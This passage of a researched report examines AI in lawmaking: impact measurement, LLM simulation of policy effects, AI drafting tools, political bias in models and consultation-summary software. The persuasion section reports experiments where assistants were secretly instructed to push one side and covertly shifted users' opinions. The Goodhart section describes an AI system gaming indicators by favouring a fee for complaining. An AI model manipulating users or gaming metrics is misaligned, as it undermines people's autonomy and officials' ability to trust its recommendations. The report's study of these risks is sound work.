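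In the Gulf, this work is at an early stage. Dubai's model for measuring legislative impact covers social, economic and political effects on individuals, society and the bodies that apply the law, according to Al Bayan. The emirate's Supreme Legislation Committee is also preparing AI programs to analyse these effects, and its secretary-general told Al Bayan that the committee was evaluating at least 111 pieces of legislation. He did not explain in either interview how the committee separates the effect of a law from other changes at the same time. In Bahrain, the Shura Council, the appointed upper house of parliament, plans to start measuring the impact of legislation after it has launched other digital projects, Akhbar Al Khaleej (2026) reported in September.

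### Separating the law from everything else

Suppose that the 14-day limit takes effect in January 2025, the same month that the government opens a complaints website. Tenants who would once have given up now complain from their phones, and complaints about late deposits rise sharply. The rise could make it look as if the amendment had backfired even if it hadn't.

One common method, the *interrupted time series*, compares the indicator after a change with the continuation of its earlier trend:

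Y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − T)·D(t) + error

- Y(t) is the indicator in month t, here the number of complaints.
- a is its level at the start of the data, when t = 0.
- b is how much it changed each month before the amendment.
- T is the month in which the amendment took effect.
- D(t) is 0 before month T and 1 from month T on.
- c is the immediate jump in month T.
- d is the change in the monthly trend after T.
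- The error is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

Suppose the data start in January 2023 and the amendment takes effect in January 2025, so T = 24. Complaints began at 200 a month and rose by 2 each month, so the old trend would give 200 + 2 × 24 = 248 in January 2025. The fitted line jumps to 308, so c is 60. After that, monthly complaints fall by 1 each month rather than rising by 2, so d is −3. A year after the amendment, the estimated effect is c + 12d = 60 − 36 = 24 more complaints a month than the old trend would give.

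The arithmetic is right, but the 24 complaints may not be an effect of the amendment. The method works only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else changed the number of complaints at the same time. Here the website also changed the number, and the formula can't separate its effect from the amendment's. The method also needs a long run of earlier data, preferably several years, because more tenants may move in some seasons than in others. One bad month often follows another, so an analyst who treats the months as unrelated will be too confident in the result.

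*Difference-in-differences* deals with the website by adding a comparison group. The emirate whose own decree still gives landlords 30 days could serve as one, since its tenants can use the website too. The formula is

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

where A is the average where the limit changed, B is the average where it did not, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after the amendment. Suppose that complaints per 1,000 tenancies rose from 50 to 65 where the limit changed and from 40 to 52 in the other emirate:

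effect = (65 − 50) − (52 − 40) = 15 − 12 = 3

On this estimate, the amendment explains only 3 of the 15 extra complaints. The method assumes that complaints in both places would have risen by the same number without the amendment. But complaints rose by exactly 30 percent in both places, so if the website increases complaints by the same percentage everywhere, rather than by the same number, the amendment had no effect. An analyst can check whether complaints in the two places moved in parallel in earlier years, but that doesn't prove that they would have done so in 2025 without the amendment.

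Complaints, like lawsuits, are a poor indicator in this case because a shorter deadline can increase them even if landlords pay no later than before. The number of days until repayment doesn't have this problem.

When a law applies to the whole country from the same day, it leaves no unaffected group to compare with. That leaves the interrupted time series, which compares trends before and after the law and works only if nothing else relevant changed at about the same time. Something else usually has changed in the UAE, which has just revised most of its federal laws and is moving its services online. The financial free zones or other countries could serve as comparisons, but their tenants and landlords may differ in many ways. The UAE's AI system could make measurement harder, because every inconsistency it removes between the emirates' laws also removes a possible comparison group.

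The government can create a comparison group by introducing a change in stages. It could apply the 14-day limit in three emirates in January and in the other four in July, drawing lots to decide which go first. Tenants in four emirates would wait six months longer for the new limit, which is a real drawback, but probably a smaller one than keeping a rule for ten years without knowing whether it works.

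### False alarms from daily tests

A statistical test at the usual 5 percent level raises an alarm 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed. For a single evaluation, that risk is acceptable. But suppose that the UAE's system follows 1,000 laws with five indicators each and tests all of them every day:

1,000 × 5 × 0.05 = 250

The office would get about 250 false alarms a day even if no law had any new effect. Many would be repeats, because an indicator that is unusually high on Monday is often still high on Tuesday. But nearly every indicator would eventually trigger a false alarm. If the daily tests were independent, an unchanged indicator would have a 79 percent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of triggering at least one within 30 days.

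The office can reduce the number of false alarms by demanding stronger evidence. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the error rate by the number of tests, so each test would use a significance level of 0.05 ÷ 5,000 = 0.00001. This limits the chance of one or more false alarms on a given day to at most 5 percent.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, for example to 10 percent. Each test has a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. The software ranks the 5,000 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.10 × k ÷ 5,000. It then raises an alarm for every indicator up to that rank.

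Both corrections miss more real effects. Suppose that 100 of the 5,000 indicators have really changed, each by three times its standard error, a measure of how much an estimate typically varies by chance. If the tests are independent, the average results would be roughly these:

| Rule | Real changes found (of 100) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85 | 245 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10 percent | 36 | 4 |
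| Bonferroni | 8 | Almost none |

Without a correction for multiple testing, about three in four alarms are false. The Bonferroni correction removes nearly all the false alarms but also misses 92 of the 100 real changes. Benjamini–Hochberg is a reasonable compromise, but it still misses almost two-thirds of the real changes.

More data would help more than a better correction, though the office would have to wait for it. Four times as much independent data would halve the standard error, and even the Bonferroni rule would then find about 94 of the 100 changes. Collecting figures every day makes sense, but judging a law that often is usually a mistake. The office could choose one main indicator for each law in advance and test it once a year. Even without a correction, that would produce about 50 false alarms a year, few enough for people to investigate.

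Sudden and serious harm is an exception. If a new customs rule stops deliveries of a medicine, the office should find out within days. A daily test with a very strict threshold would work, because a change that large would still exceed it.

A language model could make false alarms harder to recognise because it can write a plausible explanation for any of them. If a report on rising complaints includes a fluent explanation of how the 14-day limit strains small landlords, an official is less likely to wonder whether the rise was due to chance.

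### Simulating a law before adoption

How far to trust the simulations planned for the Unified Regulatory Digital Twin depends mainly on how much human behaviour they have to predict.

*Tax-benefit microsimulation* can avoid most of that. An analyst takes a large sample of households, calculates each one's taxes and benefits under the current and proposed rules, and scales up the differences to the whole population. If a government raises child benefit by 100 dirhams a month per child, a family with three children gains 300. Estimates of the immediate effect are quite reliable, as long as the sample is representative and people claim what they are owed. They are less reliable when people respond to the change, for example by working fewer hours, because the analyst has to make assumptions about their behaviour. One of the method's main uses elsewhere is analysing changes to personal income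 tax. The UAE has no such tax, but it could use the method for benefits and fees.

An *agent-based model* simulates many people who follow simple rules and influence each other. For example, a landlord might repay late if a third of the landlords nearby do so without a fine. The model can show how late repayment spreads through a city, which a calculation that treats each household separately can't. But the modeller has to choose the rules, and different rules may fit past data equally well yet give different forecasts.

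Researchers can avoid writing such rules by describing a person to a language model and asking how that person would respond. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents* (Xia, Horian and colleagues, 2026) used this method with data from a survey of 1,068 Dutch tenants about energy-saving renovations. The simulated answers were more accurate when the description included the tenant's likely worries, such as a higher rent or a temporary move, than when it covered only demographic facts. But the researchers compared the simulation with survey answers, and a tenant who says she cares a lot about a warmer home may still refuse the renovation.

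Realistic answers are also weak evidence that a model can predict the effect of a policy. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small language models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 ways of changing attitudes and behaviour on climate change. On a 100-point scale, the models' answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points per person, compared with 23 to 24 for simple regressions fitted to human data. But the models' estimates of the 11 interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions.

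A lawmaker needs to know the difference between what people do with a law and what they do without it. If a model puts everyone's answer 10 points too high in both cases, its estimate of that difference is still exactly right. A model can also estimate the difference badly even when its predicted answers are nearly right.

Li and Ji then chose the instructions that made the answers most realistic, as an official without experimental results would do. This increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine cases. The error of Claude 3 Haiku, an early Anthropic model, rose from 8 to 44 points for the effect on people's actions. A different prompt, which took the models through a psychological theory step by step, reduced their overall error to between 5 and 6 points. But the answers it produced were not consistently more realistic, so such an official would have had no reason to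 choose it.

The models were worst at predicting people's actions, partly because they linked actions too closely to beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the real participants but 0.39 in the basic simulation with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. This is a serious weakness for lawmaking, since most laws aim to change what people do. Newer models may well do better, but their developers would have to show this by checking predictions against real effects, not by showing that the simulated answers are realistic.

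Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. They had 13,835 simulated users browse real posts and tested three ways of getting them to engage with more news. Adding news posts to the feed increased engagement, as in an earlier study of human users, and the effect was similar in size relative to the amount of news added. The match is only approximate, because the human study measured watching news, while the simulation measured likes and comments.

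Moving two added news posts to the top of the feed had the largest effect, raising engagement about sixtyfold compared with an unchanged feed. The researchers had no comparable human result for this change. Each simulated user read the whole feed at once, so the effect may partly reflect how a language model processes a list.

A simple forecast can still be more accurate than an AI model. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a model trained on more than 12 million published survey results and other statistics for population groups in about 40 European countries. On opinion surveys, the model got the direction of group differences right 84 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a simple statistical model. But on a set of newer surveys, it was less accurate than assuming that each group would differ from the national average by as much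 as last time. Imam reported this result despite having founded the company that sells the model.

Imam also used the model to forecast how passengers would respond to a planned metro closure. A standard formula for how people react to longer journeys predicted that 9 percent of the affected riders would change their behaviour. The model predicted 12 percent when it was given the formula's estimate as a starting point, and 45 percent when it was not. Without the estimate, its answers also barely depended on the length of the delay. The closure has not happened yet, so Imam published a digital fingerprint of the forecast, which readers can use to check that it has not been altered when the real data arrive.

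Most EU countries don't systematically compare a law's predicted and actual effects, according to the OECD. The UAE office could do this for every simulation by recording its forecast before the law takes effect and later publishing how far off it was. After a few dozen laws, the office would know whether its simulations are more accurate than a simple guess, such as that nothing will change.

### Indicators that become targets

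In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The same happens to indicators. Suppose that a housing department's budget depends on keeping complaints about deposits low. The department could help tenants, but it could also make the complaint form longer or record complaints as "enquiries". If the government judges landlords by how quickly they repay deposits, some will repay quickly but deduct a large cleaning fee. These tactics improve the indicators but may leave tenants worse off.

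An AI system could produce the same result without anyone trying to cheat. If it searches for amendments that would reduce complaints, it may well rank a fee for complaining among the best.

Whoever chooses the indicators can make this harder by combining several. The number of complaints, the days until repayment and the share of the deposit returned are difficult to improve together without helping tenants. It also helps if someone other than the housing department collects the data. A yearly survey of randomly selected tenants would be slower than a live feed from the complaints website, but the department would have much less influence over the answers.

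### Amendments that come too quickly

Frequent amendments also make it hard to tell which change had an effect. Suppose the government cuts the limit from 30 to 14 days in January, raises it to 21 in April, and returns it to 14 in July, adding a fine for landlords who repay late. By October, landlords repay four days sooner than a year before. The fine may be the reason, or landlords may have only recently heard about the January change.

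An interrupted time series doesn't solve this, because each amendment adds a jump and a new trend to the formula, and the office has only three monthly figures to estimate both before the next amendment. That leaves almost no data to distinguish an effect from chance. Daily figures would help less than expected, because the main problem is that landlords take time to adjust and some of the early repayments still fall under the old rule.

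The government should set an evaluation date when it adopts a provision and leave the text alone until then, unless the provision is doing serious harm. Making fewer but larger amendments would leave their effects just as hard to separate, because several changes would start on the same day. Slovenia already requires a review after two years for rules adopted under emergency procedures, according to the OECD. A similar requirement would suit the UAE's decree-laws, which take effect without prior debate in the Federal National Council.

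## Drafting the amendment

If the Regulatory Intelligence Office accepts a recommendation, someone has to turn it into text that changes the law. In the tenancy example, the recommendation would be to cut the time for returning a deposit from 30 to 14 days. Suppose the drafter replaces "30 days" with "14 days" in Article 14 and stops there, although Article 41 sets a fine for landlords who have not returned a deposit "within 30 days". A landlord who paid on day 20 would then be breaking Article 14, but nobody could fine them. Both articles make sense on their own, so someone who checks only the new sentence will not see the mistake.

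### From recommendation to legal text

The ministry first gives the drafter instructions on what it wants to achieve, and the drafter comes back with questions, such as whether the 14 days include weekends and what a landlord should do if the tenant has left no bank details. A language model may well skip the questions and write one of the possible rules, just as it may choose one reading of an ambiguous text. Having the model list the open questions before it drafts anything would help, but only the ministry can answer them.

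The next choice is the legal instrument. A UAE Cabinet decision ranks below a law, so it can't normally change a deadline that a federal law sets. A program can check whether a Cabinet decision would be enough by looking up which text contains the deadline, but it can't check whether the matter is urgent enough to justify a decree-law.

If the law defines "deposit" and the draft calls it a "security sum", a court may conclude that they are different things. Software can easily spot such inconsistent terms. Changing the definition itself is riskier. If the drafter adds advance rent to the definition of "deposit" to stop landlords from relabelling the money, this also changes the meaning of every other article that uses the word, perhaps including one that caps deposits at 5 percent of the yearly rent. Software can list those articles, but a person has to check whether each still makes sense.

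The drafter could have avoided the mistake in Article 41 by referring to "the period in Article 14" instead of repeating the number. But an amendment can also make a cross-reference wrong. If it inserts a new second paragraph in Article 14, the old second paragraph becomes the third, and a reference elsewhere to "Article 14(2)" now leads to the wrong rule. A check that only confirms that Article 14(2) exists would miss this error. A database that gives every paragraph a permanent identifier could catch it.

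A program can find repeated numbers by searching the whole law for "30 days", "thirty days" and "one month". It will find the penalty clause, along with 30-day periods for repairs or rent increases that should stay as they are. A drafter can go through the results in a few minutes. The search should also cover texts outside the law, such as a ministry's standard tenancy contract.

Transitional rules settle which tenancies the new limit covers. If a tenant moved out on 10 December 2024, the new 14-day limit would set her landlord's deadline at 24 December, so he could be late under a rule that took effect about a week afterwards. The drafter can prevent this by covering only tenants who move out on or after 1 January 2025. Software could run a few hundred invented tenancies through the draft and list the odd results, but people would still have to decide what the right results are.

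Finally, officials merge the amendment into the existing law to produce a consolidated text. This is mostly mechanical, but it fails if the amendment replaces "thirty" in an article where the word occurs twice, or if two amending laws change the same sentence. If the UAE connects the consolidated text directly to enforcement, a merging error would change how the law is enforced without anyone having approved the change.

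| Step | What a program can check | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Whether each standard question has an answer | What the rule should achieve |
| Instrument | Whether it ranks high enough | Whether the matter is urgent |
| Wording | Format and some contradictions | Whether the words produce the intended rule |
| Definitions | Undefined or inconsistent terms | Whether a new definition suits every article that uses it |
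| Cross-references | Missing or shifted targets, repeated numbers | Which repeated numbers should change |
| Transitional rules | Missing dates, results for test cases | Which results are fair |
| Consolidation | Whether each instruction fits exactly one place | What to do when amendments clash |

The check for contradictions could use the formal logic described earlier. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* suggests using its method to warn drafters while they write, when the text is much easier to change than after it becomes law.

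### Tools in parliaments and ministries

The US House of Representatives has automated much of the last step. American bills often consist of instructions to strike some words and insert others, which are hard to follow without the law at hand. The Comparative Print Suite finds these instructions in a bill, retrieves the provisions they affect and applies the changes to them, according to the House Office of the Clerk's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*. Staff can then see how the bill would alter current law.

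The House Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2021) explains that commercial comparison software handles simple bills accurately but often fails when the structure of the text changes. The office piloted the new tool with 13 people from five committees and 15 staff of the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft the House's bills. It asked them about accuracy and ease of use, and their feedback was positive.

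Those lawyers are well placed to notice a wrong result, so their approval is some evidence that the software is accurate. But opinions don't give an error rate, and users are less likely to notice an amendment that the software has missed than one it has carried out wrongly. The House released the tool to all its offices in October 2022, and all staff can use the basic version, which compares bills with each other (House Office of the Clerk, *Comparative Print Suite*, 2023). Staff must take an online course before they can use the advanced version, which shows how a bill changes current law (House Office of the Clerk, *Comparative Print Suite*, 2024). In 2026, the House Office of the Clerk was still refining how the software processes language.

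For the tenancy amendment, such a tool would show Article 14 with "30" struck out and "14" inserted. The markup would be accurate, but it would not reveal the mistake in Article 41, because the draft doesn't amend that article.

France has used a language model for a different job, helping officials keep up with the amendments that members of parliament propose. *LLaMandement*, a model that the French public finance directorate built from Meta's LLaMA, summarises amendments and helps prepare the briefing notes that ministers use in debates. The average amendment is about two pages long, and officials process tens of thousands a year. According to the paper *LLaMandement* (2024), the directorate used AI summaries successfully for the 2024 finance bill, but this is the developers' own assessment, and the model is now old.

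*CRS tried to use AI* (FedScoop, 2026) reports a more recent American test of summaries, in which the Congressional Research Service used AI to try to reduce its backlog of bill summaries. Fewer than 3 percent of the results met its standards. The service's director gave that figure to a House committee and also told it that $1.6 million would help the service hire AI staff and obtain a specialised model, so she had some reason to stress how poor the existing results were. The service may also demand more of a summary for Congress than a French official demands of a note for a colleague. Even so, this is a bad result for a task that seems easier than drafting, since the bill is already written.

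The UK government's AI tools are mainly for research. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for the civil service, presented a prototype called Lex in 2024. Lex searches legislation by meaning and drafts the explanatory notes that accompany government bills, according to UKAuthority. These notes are a sensible place to start because they don't change the law, although a wrong note can mislead people who rely on it. The team still describes the public version of Lex's search service as experimental.

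The incubator's other tool, Parlex, searches parliamentary debates and questions as well as legislation and case law, according to DSIT, the science and technology department that runs it. An official could use it to find which members have complained about deposits and what ministers promised them. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Government* (2025), the minister Ian Murray described Parlex as a search and analysis tool, not a new forecasting system. Parlex reached the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office in November 2025. It can help a ministry write better instructions, but it doesn't show whether AI can turn those instructions into law.

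### How well AI drafts

In an early case from 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance that councillor Ramiro Rosário had ChatGPT write, about who pays when thieves steal a water meter. He didn't tell his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it until after the vote. The case showed that a chatbot could write a short ordinance that councillors would accept. But a vote is a poor test of drafting, because councillors mostly judge the policy, and drafting mistakes tend to become apparent when someone applies the rule.

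A proper test of AI drafting would have professional drafters grade AI-written provisions without knowing who wrote them. Researchers have mostly tested other skills. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) lists studies in which models took the American law-school entrance test, law exams and the bar exam, or interpreted statutes. Interpreting a rule and writing one are related skills, but a drafter also has to foresee cases that nobody has described.

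The closest experiments involve other legal documents. In *LawFlow* (2025), a legal expert reviewed two business agreements drafted by a language model and preferred one of them to a law student's version. The model's version was clearer and more complete, and it provided for the owners' children, whom the student agreements had left out. The model was also useful as a reviewer, flagging a clause on selling shares that did not explain how to value them. Two agreements are far too few to establish how often a model drafts better than a law student, which is itself an undemanding standard.

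*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compared consumer complaints drafted by AI and by humans. One model scored highly, partly because it cited suitable laws and set out the necessary grounds. The evaluators often praised the human drafts for their strategy and attention to detail, including how they anticipated the other side's defences. Lawmaking also requires anticipating how people will try to avoid a rule. A good drafter would expect some landlords to rename the deposit "advance rent", but a model that follows its instructions closely may miss this.

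AI can also write the official reasons for an amendment. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) gave several models descriptions of 15 changes to Romanian law and compared the reasons they wrote with the official ones. Another language model and a text-similarity program scored the reasons, so the results don't show what a drafter would think of them. The models also received each amendment before writing the reasons, so a high score would show that they can justify a decision someone has already made. An office that drafts this way could produce convincing reasons for a bad amendment as easily as for a good one.

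### The US transportation department's plan

The US Department of Transportation went further than any of these experiments. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the department planned to write federal regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft an unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. Its regulations cover areas including aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals.

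The officials' main argument was speed. Writing a complex regulation can take months or years. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told staff the model could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The officials had a reasonable case, because regulatory documents contain a lot of standard text, and an outdated safety rule stays in force while officials write the new one.

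In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that resembled a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the rule itself. Another employee recalled that the presenter dismissed much of the preamble, the part that explains the rule, as "word salad". But US agencies must give reasons for their rules, and courts can strike down a rule if the reasons in its preamble are inadequate.

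Staff worried that errors could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. The presenter said staff would catch the errors, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in the previous year, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were left to check. According to meeting notes, Zerzan also told colleagues that they did not even need a very good rule, only one that was "good enough".

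Elizabeth Skerry of the advocacy group Public Citizen argues in *Don't Believe the Hype* that checking an AI's evidence would probably take longer than having experts gather the evidence themselves, because people would have to verify every item the AI relied on and look for evidence it had left out. This is plausible for a rule on the strength of pipelines, where gathering evidence is most of the work. It is less plausible for a rule that only updates an address. An agency could find out for which rules checking takes longer by timing both methods on the same rules. Public Citizen opposes AI at every stage of rulemaking, so it is not a neutral judge.

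The department's uses of AI reported since then are more modest. It uses AI agents to sort public comments and detect their sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). Its July 2026 AI policy ties the degree of oversight to how often and how long people use a system and how large its impact is (Department of Transportation, 2026). Under that policy, a safety regulation should get close oversight, which is hard to combine with a 20-minute draft. ProPublica did not name the aviation rule, so a reader of the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, would have no obvious way to recognise it.

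Other agencies have similar plans. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Former officials warned Lee that courts may overturn actions agencies take with such tools, because agencies must show reasoned decision-making and usually no one can know how an AI system reached its conclusion. An agency can answer part of this objection if its staff work out the reasons themselves and use the model only for the wording.

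### Where the time goes

How much AI can shorten lawmaking depends on how much of the total time goes to the stages it speeds up. If those stages take a share p of the time, and AI makes them s times as fast, then

new time ÷ old time = (1 − p) + p ÷ s

Suppose a law takes 12 months, with three spent on drafting, three on consultation, four on negotiation between ministries and two on approval. If AI makes drafting ten times as fast, the total falls to 9.3 months. Even instant drafting would only reduce it to nine. The UAE's target, on one reading, is a 70 percent cut, which is possible only if the stages that AI speeds up currently take at least 70 percent of the total time.

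These lengths are invented, and governments rarely publish real ones. One exception is a rule about the Department of Transportation's own rulemaking procedures, which the department proposed on 16 May 2025 and issued in final form on 27 April 2026, 346 days later (Department of Transportation, 2026). A 20-minute first draft would have saved none of those days, because they all came after the proposal. AI might have shortened some of the work done in that time, such as sorting comments or writing the final text, but the dates don't show how long that work took.

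Drafting is the easiest stage to shorten, but some of its slowness is useful. Writing down the reasons for a rule can be complicated and time-consuming, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. While writing, officials may find that they have no good reason for the rule, or that they have not decided when the 14 days start. If a model fills the gap with fluent text, officials may not notice the problem until a landlord's lawyer finds it. It therefore seems safer to have people write the instructions and the main reasons, and let the model produce the standard clauses and the consolidated text.

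AI can sort comments during consultation, but the public still needs time to read the draft. Sorting can also remove a check if officials read only the totals. Suppose a tenants' group welcomes the 14-day limit but points out that the penalty clause still refers to 30 days. A sentiment tool would probably count this as support, which is correct, but officials who saw only the totals would miss the most useful comment they received.

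Negotiation mostly takes time because people disagree. Skerry writes that the biggest obstacle for US agencies is corporate and political opposition to finishing rules. A language model can't remove that opposition, but it could help with the redrafting. If ministers settle late in the evening on 21 days, software could update Article 14, the penalty clause and the standard contract within minutes, and a drafter could check the changes before the next meeting. The French summaries are useful in a similar way. Parliament sets the timetable, so faster summaries give officials more time to think about each amendment.

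The UAE can already approve a law very quickly by issuing it as a decree-law, which fewer people have to approve. If the average time for a new law falls after 2027, the cause could be faster drafting or more decree-laws. The government could show which by publishing how long each stage took, separately for ordinary laws and decree-laws.

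## Bias, manipulation and the choice of goals

An amendment can be well drafted, legally sound and based on accurate data, and still favour one group over another in a way that nobody in government decided on. Suppose that the UAE's system compares three time limits for returning a deposit. A shorter limit gets tenants their money sooner, but landlords who have to inspect in a hurry deduct more as a precaution, so there are more disputes. The system gives each limit a score and recommends the one with the lowest:

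score = average wait in days + w × disputes per 1,000 tenancies

| Limit | Average wait | Disputes per 1,000 | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6 days | 48 | **15.6** | 30 | 102 |
| 14 days | 12 days | 30 | 18 | **27** | 72 |
| 30 days | 24 days | 20 | 28 | 34 | **64** |

The weight w is the number of days of waiting that count as much as one extra dispute per 1,000 tenancies. The system recommends 7 days if w is below about 0.33, 14 days if it is between 0.33 and 1.2, and 30 days if it is above 1.2, even though the facts are the same in each case. More data on tenancies would make the estimates of waits and disputes more accurate, but it can't show which w is right, because w expresses how much a government cares about quick repayment compared with avoiding disputes.

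This formula at least shows the weight. A language model asked for "the best deposit period" has to make the same trade-off, but its answer contains no number that an official could look up and change.

### Where preferences enter

A model can pick up a slant from its training text, and again when developers adjust it using people's ratings of its answers.

The foreign laws an AI system consults can also bias its recommendations. A country that considers regulating deposits and decides against it usually passes no law, so a system that tracks new legislation abroad will find the countries that regulated but miss those that chose not to. It may then report an international trend towards regulation that results partly from looking only at new laws.

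The indicators also matter because they favour whatever is easy to count. The firm that builds the system also writes its standing instructions, which users normally don't see. An instruction to eliminate rules by default, such as DOGE's, can bias every result.

The order and range of the options can make one of them look reasonable. A 14-day limit seems moderate in a list of 7, 14 and 30 days, and strict in a list of 14, 30 and 60.

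### Political slant in current models

Language models lean left of centre in most tests. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged about −8, but its answers varied so much that this slight conservative lean could be due to chance.

It is less clear that the lean carries over to decisions about actual laws. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, first gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models generally agreed more with the left than with the right. He then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums and had them vote yes or no. In these votes, five of the eight models in the analysis agreed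 most with Die Mitte, a centrist party.

This centrism may come partly from memorized referendum results. The models received the title and date of each referendum, and GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 47 of the 48. If it was repeating results from its training data, it would look about as centrist as the Swiss electorate.

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, also used real decisions but still found a centre-left lean and a clear bias against right-conservative parties. They had models vote on 15,765 motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, showing them only the action each motion called for, without the arguments. Most of the models were small and are now old, so the direction of the slant may have changed.

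Two of Barmettler's models had a different bias, which was against change of any kind. Grok voted yes in only three referendums and a model from Mistral in eight, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. An office that used such a model would get few recommendations and might conclude that its laws needed little change.

But Grok behaved differently as a writer. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write on 107 proposals from the Swedish election campaign. When the request was neutral, Grok wrote mostly in favour of the proposal on 50 issues, DeepSeek on 38 and GPT on two. The proposals came from different political directions, so this is a tendency to support whatever is proposed. A ministry would probably like working with such a model, because it would get a favourable background paper for almost any idea.

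None of these scales fits the UAE well. The country has no political parties, and a European left-right scale doesn't measure how a model weighs the interests of citizens against those of foreign residents, or an emirate's against the federation's. The results on language are more useful, because the UAE's system is supposed to work in Arabic and English. Barmettler put each referendum to the models in four languages. GPT-5.4 was consistent across them 98 percent of the time and Mistral's model 50 percent. One of the four was Romansh, which has only about 60,000 regular speakers, so models may be more consistent between Arabic and English. The office could check by generating every recommendation in both languages and comparing the results.

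Training a model locally may not remove its political slant. Barmettler cites research in which Chinese models favoured centralised government and Western models favoured liberal-democratic values. In his own questionnaire, however, a model's country of origin did not predict its position. He also found that models from different families agreed with each other more than politicians from the same party did. An office that consults five models may therefore get much less variety of opinion than it expects.

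### Suggestions that change the user's mind

An official who disagrees with a slanted draft can rewrite it, unless working with the draft has already changed their opinion. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) showed how this can happen in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They had 1,506 people in the United States write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others got suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

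People whose writing assistant was slanted towards one side were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. Most people with a slanted assistant considered its suggestions balanced. The instructions that created the slant were only a sentence or two long. The software repeated them as people wrote, to keep the suggestions on the chosen side even if the writer argued the opposite.

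*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two more experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later ran, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who wrote with a slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

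In the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions weeks in advance and used four topics, including the death penalty. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Warning people that the assistant was biased made no difference, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings have worked better for other tasks. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people sorted items into categories with the help of a faulty AI system. A warning generally led them to copy fewer of the system's errors, although in one of the three experiments it helped only when they later worked without the AI. Sorting tasks have right answers that a warned person can look for, but questions about the death penalty and the choice of w do not.

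These experiments probably overstate the effect on professional drafters. The researchers slanted the assistants on purpose, measured opinions soon afterwards, and recruited people who may not have thought much about the subject. Someone who has worked on tenancy law for 20 years should be harder to sway. But drafters would use the system every day, often on subjects where they have no firm opinion. As a simple precaution, officials can write down their aim and preferred option before they open the system's draft.

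### AI summaries of public consultations

Public comments can reveal a preference that officials and their software have missed, if the comments reach officials in recognisable form. The UK's Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult to sort them. For each question, the software proposes a list of themes, which policy staff can edit. A language model then assigns each response to one or more themes, and staff check the result.

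Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested Consult on around 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as injections. Consult's labels had an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1 against the reviewers' final labels. The reviewers left its labels unchanged for 60 percent of responses and typically spent 23 seconds on each response. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored only slightly higher, at 0.81, when compared with each other. But the reviewers in the Scottish test saw Consult's labels before choosing their own, which probably raised its score. The evaluators also belonged to the team that built the tool.

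The evaluation reports that the reviewers' corrections barely affected the ranking of themes, which it calls the main driver of policy recommendations. That is true of the average theme, but on one question the corrections changed which theme came first. Consult's most common theme originally had 318 responses and the second had 277. After the corrections, the second led by 329 to 250, so the uncorrected version would have given a minister the wrong answer about what people mentioned most often.

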